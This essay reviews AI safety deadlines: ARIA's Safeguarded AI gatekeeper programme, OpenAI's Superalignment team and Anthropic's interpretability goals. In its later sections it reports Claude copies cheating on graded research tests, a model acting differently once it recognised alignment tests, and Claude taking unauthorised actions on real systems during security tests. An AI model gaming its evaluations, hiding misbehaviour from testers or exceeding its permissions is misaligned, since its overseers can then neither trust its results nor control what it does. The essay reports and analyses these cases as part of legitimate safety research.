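Engineers already build useful world models for narrow jobs such as aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and they routinely write specifications for tasks such as keeping a robot from hitting things. For driving, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a ranked set of rules and a model of the traffic, the weather and the other road users. The car would monitor whether the model's assumptions still held and fall back on a smaller set of safety rules if they didn't.

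A proof may not guarantee safety in practice if it leaves out physical details. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same parts of a memory chip over and over until bits flip in neighbouring parts. Even software that has been proved correct can fail on a chip vulnerable to this attack. Omohundro himself uses this example, and he proposes adding the chip's materials and electromagnetic behaviour to the model. He would do the same throughout engineering, which is why the list of projects includes a formal model of mechanical engineering.

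Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physical laws can't show whether a molecule is toxic to people without facts about human cells. They also respond to the broader objection that the world is too complicated to model. A dangerous AI, they argue, would itself have to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans, so accurate models must be possible. This is a good point, but the safety model has the harder task, because it has to cover every harmful effect of any plan the AI might propose, while a dangerous AI needs to understand only one plan that works.

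Harm is even harder to define. Suppose a company wants a proof that its chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether a piece of advice does harm can depend on almost anything about the person who follows it. The company could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the company would have to find out what the chatbot believes, which is the problem ARC has been trying to solve. The company could also measure something simpler, such as complaints, but an AI that optimises hard for few complaints may find ways to reduce them without reducing harm.

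Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm based on formal definitions of cause, though Dalrymple and colleagues say that neither idea is easy to formalise in general. As an exercise, Hatfield-Dodds suggested writing a specification for a biology laboratory that would block dangerous experiments without also blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who studies how to prevent catastrophic pandemics. With the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, mathematicians agreed on the statement but went 167 years without a proof.

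In 2023, Dalrymple proposed a more modest goal. He hoped to protect people's physical boundaries without defining everything they value, much as keeping a concert below 80 decibels protects the audience's hearing without requiring any understanding of music. Such a rule might cover violence and pandemics but would leave out cancer, which develops inside the boundary. He thought limits like these could keep people safe for a few weeks while they looked for something better. Kolly and Segerie warned that relying on such limits for decades could be risky.

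Even specifications for ordinary software often have holes. A specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in ascending order, which a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026) reports that 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks for AI-written verified code were too loose. An AI can therefore score well on these benchmarks even if some of its proofs guarantee the wrong thing. Property-based testing, which tries many inputs to see whether a stated property ever fails, exposed the holes. Hypothesis, the tool Hatfield-Dodds works on, uses the same method.

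The newsletter's editor has concluded that a proof can close the gap between a program and its specification, but not the gap between the specification and the world. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* therefore treats proof as one layer of defence among several, and the editor has renamed the newsletter to match. The new priorities include securing SSH, the software used to log in to remote computers. The editor also wants to confine an AI so that it can affect the world only through code it has proved correct, which is close to ARIA's original idea of a gatekeeper. Omohundro has told the editor that he would rather try to close the gap between specifications and the world than settle for layers.

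## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme: planned and actual milestones

Dalrymple's 2023 roadmap had no funding. Safeguarded AI, the programme he later designed for ARIA, has £59 million, an end date and a series of published funding calls, so outsiders can compare the plan with events almost month by month.

The programme began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027, according to Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as its director in 2026. By December 2026, ARIA had funded a lot of mathematics and eight cybersecurity projects, cancelled its largest planned award, and rewritten its goals. ARIA's programme page in late November described no working gatekeeper.

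### How a gatekeeper would work

In his 2024 thesis for the programme, Dalrymple objected that tests of an AI cover only the situations somebody thought to try. He wanted a powerful general-purpose AI to help produce narrower controllers that came with a guarantee. For example, a company that wanted AI to balance supply and demand on a power grid would use one of these controllers instead of connecting the general-purpose AI to the grid.

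People and AI would write the world model and a specification, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout. AI would then train the controller and search for a proof that the controller stays within that limit. The controller could run the grid only if the proof passed a check. The system would also have a monitor and a more cautious backup, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving example.

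One form the proof certificate could take, from Dalrymple's list, is a supermartingale, which gives every possible state of the grid a danger score. The score is never negative, is at least 1 during a blackout, and never rises on average while the controller is running. If the grid starts with a score of 0.001, the chance of ever having a blackout is at most 0.1%. A 1% chance, for example, would bring the average score to at least 0.01, but the average can't rise above 0.001.

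Finding a suitable score for a real grid could be extremely hard, but people could leave the search to an AI they don't trust, since they would only have to check the result.

### Three objections and three areas

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each of which was meant to answer an objection he expected to hear.

| Original area | Objection | What ARIA hoped to demonstrate |
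|---|---|---|
| 1. Tools | Nobody can write down what safety means in the real world | Software that lets experts who aren't mathematicians model their own systems and specify what is safe |
| 2. Machine learning | AI with proven safety would cost too much to compete | A controller, tested in simulation, that has proven safety limits and outperforms uncertified ones |
| 3. Applications | Nobody would use it | An organisation running such a system in production |

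The tools area was the broadest. Mathematicians would define a common language for models, specifications and proofs, and software teams would build a platform and an interface for it. Social scientists would study how the people affected could agree on acceptable risks.

ARIA planned to publish the tools openly but keep the machine-learning work secure. A method for making AI reliably follow any specification would also work for people with harmful specifications.

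### What the 2024 thesis promised

Dalrymple aimed to show a "compelling proof-of-concept demonstration" in at least one narrow domain by the end of the programme. AI would have to improve on the performance and robustness of existing operations, in a domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. His examples included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks. TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported this aim when the programme launched in April 2024.

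ARIA has described the target for Safeguarded AI's applications area in different ways, though the deadline is clear. The goal was a system in production use. By June 2025, ARIA was asking for "deployable products or real pilot deployments" by the end of 2027. A finished product that no customer had installed would meet the June 2025 target but not the production goal.

In the thesis, Dalrymple also set out what he called an "aspirational theory of change". He hoped to create a scientific consensus that AI with quantitative guarantees could reduce the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level in under 15 years. Companies and governments might then agree to use superhuman AI only inside guaranteed systems until the danger had passed. This schedule depends on the programme succeeding and on others acting on the results.

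### The game behind the 15 years

Dalrymple used game theory to explain why a shorter wait might change what companies and countries do. His model has three situations, illustrated below with invented payoffs for two companies. Each number is one company's payoff, and higher is better.

| Situation | Both wait | Both race | It races, the other waits | It waits, the other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
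| Deadlock | 3 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

In a deadlock, the companies do better if both race than if both wait, so they have no reason to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, both would gain if both waited, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, a company that expects its rival to wait does best by waiting too. An agreement can then hold without anyone enforcing it, although a company that distrusts its rival will still race.

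The figure in the thesis plots the real world on two axes. One is the years of research needed to end the period of acute danger. The other is what companies would earn in the meantime from guaranteed systems, as a share of the net profit from unconstrained AI. Waiting costs less if the wait is short and the share is high.

Dalrymple put the current perception at 30 years and 3%, which is a deadlock. He hoped that after a successful programme the perception would be 13 years and 6%, and the reality 10 years and 20%. He placed both points in the stag hunt region.

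The economic shares are confusing. In the main text, Dalrymple asks for more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value, which fits the 6% point. But according to the figure's written description, the stag hunt region covers waits of up to 14 years and shares of 50% or more. Under those limits, neither the 6% point nor the 20% point would fall in any of the three regions. Perhaps the regions have sloping borders and the description gives only their outer edges.

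The drop from 30 years to 13 is a change in what people believe, not the research time the programme would save. Dalrymple gave no estimate of how long the research would take without the programme, so the figure doesn't measure how much the programme was supposed to speed it up.

The start date is also unclear. If it is the end of 2027, 13 years would run to 2040 and 10 years to 2037. Checking the 13-year figure would require asking companies and governments how long they think the research will take, while checking the 10-year figure would require waiting until somebody finishes it.

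### The plan and what happened

ARIA's June 2025 call for the main machine-learning award gave dates for the rest of the programme, and most of the later entries in the "Plan" column come from that call.

| Step | Plan | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | First call in 2024, with £3.5 million | 22 projects funded, some of them now closed |
| Platform and interface | £14.2 million for three to six teams | Call held February to April 2025; tools area fully funded by May 2026 |
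| Early application work | Small awards to study users' needs | Nine teams funded by April 2025 |
| Early machine-learning work | Call in 2025, with about four months of support | Call held; up to five teams funded for 3.5 months |
| Main machine-learning award | £18 million, from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027 | Cancelled; ARIA explained why in November 2025 |
| Requirements for the platform | Machine-learning organisation approves them in May 2026 | No such organisation |
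| Main application work | Choose two to four areas in July 2026 | Dropped in early 2026 in favour of cybersecurity |
| Full definition of the modelling language | September 2026 | Still described as an intended output that month |
| Finished platform and interface | August or September 2027 | Not yet due |
| Deployable products or pilots | End of 2027 | Not yet due; cybersecurity comes first |

The early steps went roughly to plan. ARIA opened the theory call with £3.5 million (ARIA, 2024), and its list of the resulting projects includes Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice *ARIA* lists £14.2 million for the platform and interface. ARIA had promised a first machine-learning call for 2025 and held it in April of that year. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) mentions the nine application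 teams.

Dalrymple became a technical adviser in early 2026, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over as director. In May she published a new thesis that cut the three technical areas to two. Tools remained Technical Area 1 and applications moved from 3 to 2, so "Technical Area 2" means machine learning in documents from 2025 but applications in those from mid-2026.

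The new applications area starts with cybersecurity. Innovate UK Business Connect advertised a call from 18 May to 1 July 2026, with £2.5–3.5 million for each "blue team", which would build secure software, and £2–3 million for a "red team" to attack it. By late November ARIA was funding eight projects with £22 million, on targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A second, rolling call had a cut-off on 31 October, and ARIA was still accepting proposals in early December.

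### What the programme has produced

Most of the visible output so far is preparation. ARIA's example from the original applications area is a team working on drug supply chains, led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes. It is now working with companies to build and test AI tools. This work is useful, but it is still a long way from a controller with a proof that it is safe.

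The theory teams were due to deliver a single, dissertation-length definition of the modelling language in September 2026. That month, ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed it as an "intended output". By then, at least seven of the 22 projects had closed and at least eleven were active. Projects normally close when their grants end, so a closed project has not necessarily failed.

The language may be late, but the evidence for this is weak. ARIA widened the tools area after cancelling the machine-learning award, so the old date may no longer apply. A delay caused by the funder asking for more work is different from one caused by difficulty with the original task.

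In November 2026 ARIA said it was "building and testing" the toolkit. The old schedule gives the platform teams until August or September 2027, so the toolkit was not expected to be finished yet.

### A schedule with little slack

The original schedule looked hard to keep even if nothing unexpected happened. The platform teams would receive the full language definition in September 2026 and finish about a year later, leaving application teams three or four months to turn the finished tools into products or pilots. Application teams could have started with prototypes, but any delay to the language would have used up most of those months.

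The machine-learning organisation would also have had to be set up before it could do much research. ARIA wanted a non-profit with strong security and an independent board, and would not accept a university or an ordinary company as the host. A new organisation would have had two years to hire staff, secure its computers and produce the methods the other teams depended on.

Cancelling the award affected the platform as well as the machine learning, because the new organisation was supposed to approve the platform's requirements in May 2026 and maintain its code from late 2027. ARIA now plans to turn the tools into "open, usable infrastructure", but somebody will still have to maintain them after the programme ends.

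The programme's spending is harder to trace than its dates. The theory call, the platform call, the £18 million that ARIA moved from machine learning to tools, and the £22 million for cybersecurity total £57.7 million. That would leave £1.3 million of the £59 million for nine application teams, the early machine-learning teams and the social scientists, which seems too little. Probably some of these amounts overlap, or ARIA spent less on the early calls than it offered.

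### Why ARIA changed course

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months was more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showed the same trend. He now expected ordinary commercial models to soon have many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to develop.

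He had not realised that he could stop the selection so close to the application deadline. When he told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose no team, one asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA's chief executive agreed.

ARIA gave a related reason for dropping the second applications phase. It had hoped to show companies a safer way to offer powerful AI, by giving customers guaranteed products instead of open access to a general-purpose chatbot. This assumed that companies might keep AI with dangerous uses off the open market, but ARIA wrote that AI progress had proved this assumption wrong. Guaranteed products reduce the danger much less if anyone can also get the underlying AI.

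Ammann gave a further, political reason in the May 2026 thesis: she thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so she wanted to make society more resilient instead. Cybersecurity suits this aim because it can help even if AI companies never agree to restrict their models. In its call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA argues that attackers already have an advantage, since they need only one way in while defenders have to secure every one, and that AI is making weaknesses easier to find.

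Dalrymple's leading idea for the first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between places such as power stations and water systems. The US defence research agency DARPA had set a precedent with its HACMS programme, which used formal verification to build a quadcopter that TNW called unhackable. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, later became ARIA's chief executive. Dalrymple told TNW in 2024 that proofs like these depend on assumptions about what an attacker can physically do to the system.

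### Was the programme overtaken or behind?

The argument that AI progress overtook the programme is strongest for the machine-learning award. ARIA largely wanted AI that could write proofs and verified code. AI has since become very good at both, so paying a new organisation £18 million to build a weaker system would have been a waste.

Dalrymple said in the interview that he expected ARIA to choose no team, and he connected this to the falling value of the work. But weak applications could have had the same effect. His 2024 thesis had listed as an open question whether ARIA would attract strong enough people to the UK for this area. Applicants then had 14 weeks to submit a plan for a new non-profit, with at least £3.6 million of conditional funding from elsewhere. It would not be surprising if few good teams managed this.

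General AI progress replaced only part of what the award would have funded. One of the award's four technical objectives was to train controllers that perform well and can be proved safe, and AI that writes excellent proofs about ordinary code may still struggle with proofs about neural networks. The award would also have created a secure institution with a public mission, which better commercial models do not provide.

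ARIA had required each applicant to propose a measure of progress for all four objectives, test existing tools on it, and predict how the results would change over two years. The predictions had to account for general improvements in AI as well as the applicant's own work. Applying the same measures to ordinary commercial models at the end of 2027 would help show how much of the planned research had become unnecessary. If those models still did badly at training controllers that can be proved safe, it would be too generous to describe that part of the award as "overtaken".

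AI progress only partly overtook the applications area. It did not make a safer power grid less valuable, and a supply-chain company could still use AI with guarantees. But ARIA had a broader purpose, which depended on what AI companies would release. Once those companies had made powerful models widely available, a demonstration on the grid would have done less to reduce the risk ARIA cared about. It is fair to say that AI progress overtook this broader purpose, but that doesn't show that the original application projects would have failed.

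Dalrymple had expected international agreement to follow a successful demonstration, but ARIA lowered its hopes for agreement before there had been a demonstration. Faster AI progress probably made agreement harder, since a ten-year wait is less attractive to a company that expects superhuman AI within three years. But Segerie had already found governments uninterested in a joint AI laboratory, so the idea might have failed even if AI had progressed more slowly.

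ARIA therefore had good reason to stop the machine-learning award, and probably also had trouble finding somebody to do the work. Neither shows that the programme as a whole is late, since its main deadline is still about a year away.

Success by that deadline will be harder to judge than it would have been under the 2024 plan. Ammann still wants demonstrations in critical domains, but she expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends, which is a normal hope for open tools. A disappointing demonstration in 2027 would therefore not show whether the programme had succeeded by its new standard.

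### A market on the first gatekeeper

Manifold, a website where people trade predictions for play money, hosted an early outside test. In *Will a gatekeeper proof of concept be at least informally published*, users could bet on whether a prototype would appear by the middle of 2025. Toy problems and research prototypes counted, as did a prototype from outside ARIA if it cited the programme or similar ideas.

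In April 2025 the price on Manifold implied an 88% chance, but only three people had traded. Around the closing date at the start of July, the implied chance was 1%. The traders evidently didn't know of any prototype that would count, even under these generous terms. If there was none, the April forecast gets a Brier score of 0.77, about three times as bad as the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

This prediction market is a poor measure of expert opinion, because a price set by three people can reflect one enthusiast's view. It also doesn't show that ARIA missed a milestone, since the market's creator chose the date and ARIA had promised a demonstration only by the end of 2027. It is more consistent with Segerie's complaint that Dalrymple's 2023 roadmap had led to no public prototype.

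A companion market, Manifold's *Will a gatekeeper be deployed in the real world by EoY 2025?*, required a company with actual customers to use a gatekeeper for quality control. Its price fell from 66% in June 2025 to 15% at the end of the year. One trader pointed out that a simple automated check in a factory, or even a thermostat, might count, although it would provide little evidence about controlling dangerous AI. The creator replied that it didn't matter how advanced the AI was. The remaining 15% may reflect this loose definition and the small number of traders more than any real chance that somebody had deployed a gatekeeper.

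### Other forecasters also expected too little

Like Dalrymple, many forecasters underestimated AI. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) were the furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

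Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of the year. They had reached 94% by September.

These results suggest that Dalrymple's mistake was an ordinary one. They also support his account of why he changed his mind, because the surprise he described in November 2025 continued well into 2026.

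They are weaker evidence about what he should have known when he wrote the thesis in early 2024. Todd's forecasts come from a later period, and they aren't independent, since a single burst of progress could make nearly all of them wrong in the same direction. AI forecasts have also been wrong in the opposite direction. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected the Singularity in about 2008.

The forecasting error was an ordinary one, but it may still expose a weakness in the plan. Dalrymple wanted the programme because he thought AI might soon become dangerously capable, and the same progress could make a specialised machine-learning project obsolete before it finished. The main award was not due to start until about 18 months into the programme, and was to last two years. At the pace he described, of four or five leading models a year, eight to ten more would have appeared during those two years.

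ARIA's newer work is less exposed to this risk. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an ARIA essay about the cybersecurity call, tells teams to use whatever AI they can get and to work in eight-week sprints, adjusting their goals as they go. A team that starts in January 2027 will have time for six full sprints before the programme ends. If AI improves faster than expected again, the team can choose a harder target within weeks. Judging whether the team delivered on time will then require a record of each target it replaced.

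## Deadlines set by AI companies for alignment and interpretability

ARIA changed its plans because of AI models that other organisations had built. An AI company that sets a safety deadline for itself builds its own models, employs the safety researchers and decides how much computing power they get, so it can end the work long before the deadline.

OpenAI gave its Superalignment team until July 2027 to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, but dissolved the team in May 2024. Anthropic set a 2027 goal for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Its interpretability team still exists, and the team's methods have improved a lot but don't yet seem close to the goal.

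### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human, then scale up the researcher's work with huge amounts of computing power. It listed three steps towards building one. The team would first develop a training method for tasks that people find hard to judge. It would then check the resulting model by automating the search for bad behaviour and suspicious internal activity. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them.

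None of these steps had its own date. OpenAI said it would share more of its roadmap later, but outsiders could not use the announcement to tell after a year or two whether the team was on schedule.

### Small models supervising large ones

The team published its best-known result in December 2023, five months after the announcement. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied whether people could supervise models smarter than themselves. They had no superhuman models to study, so they used small models to supervise large ones.

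They first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they trained a copy of the large model on the correct answers, which showed the best the student could do.

Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (best possible − supervisor)

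If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered 15 of a possible 30 points, or half the gap. A student that copied all its supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it. The researchers hoped the student would do better than that because a large model has already learned a great deal, so the labels might only need to indicate the task.

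| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | With the best simple improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Roughly a quarter to a half with weak supervisors | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Almost none with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the models were closer in size | Better, especially for large students |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Still far from the full gap |

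The researchers improved results on the language questions by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. For chess, they used a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one. No method worked well on all three tasks.

The poor result on chatbot answers is the most worrying, because companies use this kind of prediction to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably work badly on superhuman models and that solving the problem would take "qualitatively new techniques".

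The experiment may also have been too easy. The large models had learned from text by people who could already do these tasks, but nobody has written down superhuman knowledge. Human mistakes may be easier for a future AI to imitate than a small model's mistakes were for the large models, which is the danger of the human simulator in ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge.

Still, this was a good start, because the team had turned an abstract worry into an experiment that other researchers could repeat with few resources and try to improve on.

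### The end of the team

In mid-May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned from OpenAI. Within days OpenAI dissolved the team, just over 10 months into its planned 48, and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had become secondary to products. He joined Anthropic later that month.

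The sources who told Fortune that the team never received its promised computing power also described how vague the promise was. One said that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20% or spread it over the four years. It could have meant equal amounts each year, or 1–2% for three years and nearly all the rest in the fourth.

On that last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little computing power in its first ten months without breaking its promise. But OpenAI drew the team's computing power from its regular budget, which it reassessed every quarter, so the team had little reason to count on a huge allocation in year four.

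The promised computing power would also have become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company grew. If the total grew tenfold, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the new total. A promise that set an amount for each year would have been much easier to check and harder to put off.

### The goal without the team

OpenAI's deadline for solving alignment is seven months away, and the original announcement is still on its website. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set an internal goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, covering AI research in general. That is eight months after the date by which OpenAI had hoped to solve alignment with the help of automated researchers, which suggests that the 2023 schedule was too short even for the first step of building those researchers.

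In April 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which copies of its AI, Claude, worked on the weak-to-strong problem. Two human researchers had spent seven days refining earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude then recovered 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. However, The Decoder reported that the gain disappeared in production.

The copies of Claude also found ways to cheat that the researchers had not expected. In its technical account, Anthropic concluded that automated research was already practical when a computer could grade the results, and that the hard part was now designing tests that an AI could work towards without exploiting their flaws.

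A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had Claude work on ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Its best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving Claude the humans' ideas as a starting point did not help. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

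This is progress toward the automated researcher OpenAI wanted, but only on problems that people already know how to measure, whereas OpenAI wanted it for problems that people can't judge reliably. Chen and colleagues chose measurable problems partly because mistakes are easier to catch there than in work such as eliciting latent knowledge.

The team and its goal should therefore be judged separately. The team delivered a useful early result and then ceased to exist. Its research was producing results and AI progress had made its purpose more urgent, so neither "abandoned as failing" nor "overtaken" describes its end well.

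OpenAI's deadline has not yet passed, but the company will almost certainly miss it. Its test was to convince the machine learning and safety community that the problem had been solved, and many in that community think it has not been. For example, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) describes most current models as pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

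### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's goal was to get to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

In the essay, Amodei also wrote that he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a true "MRI for AI", able to diagnose problems reliably in even very advanced systems, within 5 to 10 years (by 2030 to 2035). He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable not to understand such systems, which implies that he thought interpretability was needed by roughly then.

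The 2027 goal is a target between the two. It sounds only a little easier than the MRI, which Amodei expected at least three years later, so he probably knew it was a stretch. He also wrote that every advance would help, so the research would still have value if it missed the target.

"By 2027" could mean by the start of 2027, which is less than four weeks away, or by the end, which would leave Anthropic about a year.

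### How to test the claim

Nobody knows how many undiscovered problems a real model has, so nobody can calculate what share of them a tool detects. The obvious alternative is to plant problems in a model and count how many the tool finds.

Suppose auditors examine 100 models, 50 of which have a hidden flaw. Using interpretability tools to find 45 of the flawed models, while wrongly flagging 5 of the sound ones, would be a reasonable pass. A second group of auditors without those tools would help show whether the flaws were easy to find anyway.

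Most of the same tool's alarms could still be false. If only 20 of 1,000 models had a flaw, it would catch 18 of them but also flag 98 models without the flaw, so only about one in six flagged models would have it. A definition of "reliably" should therefore include a limit on false alarms as well as a detection rate.

Amodei described a small test of this kind. One team at Anthropic planted a problem in a model, and several other teams found it, some with interpretability tools. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind praised the exercise but noted that the searchers had been given data that included some obviously suspicious training documents. Some of the solutions therefore amounted to a fancy text search.

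Anthropic has since set a clearer goal for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a February 2026 goal to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of success and reported finishing on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. It judged the result itself, but it had specified the comparison in advance, which it did not do for its interpretability goal.

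### What the tools can do

Individual neurons in a language model usually respond to a mix of unrelated concepts. Much of Amodei's optimism rested on sparse autoencoders, which find combinations of neurons, called features, that each respond to a single concept. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case Anthropic had found about 3% of them.

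It is also hard to tell what a feature does. In an example from May in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, and two very similar features for "green" became active. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other had no effect, because it was mostly about the numerical codes that programmers use for colours.

The researchers then gave Claude ten small, deliberately confusing groups of similar features and asked it to pick out the one in each group that affected the model's answer. On their scale, 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. With the standard descriptions of each feature, Claude scored 0.446, barely better than guessing. When it also saw which later features each one influenced, it scored 0.355.

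*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that gives its results in plain English. It uses two copies of a model. The first turns a piece of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which encourages descriptions that include the important information.

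This method helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases in which Claude had treated a situation as a test without saying so, which is the sort of problem Amodei wanted interpretability to find. But training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers had to confirm their findings with other methods.

Outside assessments are more cautious. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, notes that not all the features found by sparse autoencoders are understandable or useful. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review tended to agree with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It found Anthropic's report "far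 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The review was brief, relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, and did not test interpretability. Anthropic also had the right to veto it, though it removed nothing. Still, if Anthropic could reliably detect most problems in its models, it should have been able to make a much stronger case.

### Google DeepMind lowers its aims

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It now works on smaller problems that might help AGI go well, and measures its progress by whether a method succeeds at a concrete task.

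The change came partly from disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which the team had spent much of 2024 studying. The team had made them more accurate at reproducing a model's internal activity, but could not tell how useful a given gain in accuracy was. It learned much more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that detectors built from these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this mostly turned out to be false. The features were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

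The main example Nanda's team gave of the new approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests, but largely because it could tell that they were tests. Researchers found the difference in the model's internal activity between two contrasting prompts and used it to suppress this awareness. The rate of misbehaviour then rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this very simple method. The adjustment itself might have caused some of the misbehaviour, though Nanda's team doubted it.

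The team answered "Maybe?" when asked whether they were just giving up. They had given up on complete reverse-engineering but thought they could make AI safer without it.

One reader objected that important discoveries rarely come from planning for impact, since Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics before he invented it. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Both points are fair, but the first is a better argument for funding some open-ended research than for expecting results by 2027.

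Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the original ambition more fully in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that if you don't know why a safety method works, you can't know when it will stop working. He also saw faster progress than Nanda's team did. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, with 64 channels each, to explain one simple behaviour. By 2025, Gao's group could explain a behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

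However, Gao's group had trained new models specifically to be easy to understand, which is much easier than explaining an existing one. He suggested a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a 2018 model, as the next milestone, but gave no date for it. He also admitted that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding. His approach may prove better in the long run, but it is very unlikely to meet Amodei's deadline.

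### Anthropic's team changes direction too

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how neural networks work, but over the past year had moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future. Anthropic also needed help investigating real incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed several cases in which Claude had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests.

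Amodei's 2027 target was to detect problems, which doesn't require a complete understanding of the model, so Lindsey's announcement isn't necessarily a retreat from it. A team that works on monitoring and investigating misbehaviour may be more likely to meet that target. The change is more of a retreat from the "MRI for AI", which was supposed to reveal a model's inner workings fully.

The incidents also show that detecting a problem isn't enough to fix it. Anthropic blamed them partly on Claude's motivated reasoning and its willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier reports but had not fixed them. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", which may be part of the reason.

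### The risk of losing the team

When researchers estimate how long a project will take, they usually consider how hard the problem is. The Superalignment team's history shows that they should also consider whether their employer will keep the project going.

Suppose a four-year project has a 60% chance of success if the team stays together, but each year there is a 20% chance that the company closes the team or gives it other work. The team then has a 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% chance of lasting four years, which cuts the project's chance of success to about 25%. These numbers are invented, but even a modest yearly risk of losing the team can lower the chance of success more than the technical difficulty does.

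An outside funder can also cancel a project, as ARIA did. Inside a company, though, the safety team competes for computing power with the products whose revenue pays for it, and the team's leaders may resign if they are refused it too often. Amodei's goal carries some of the same risk, although his team has so far continued with changed methods.

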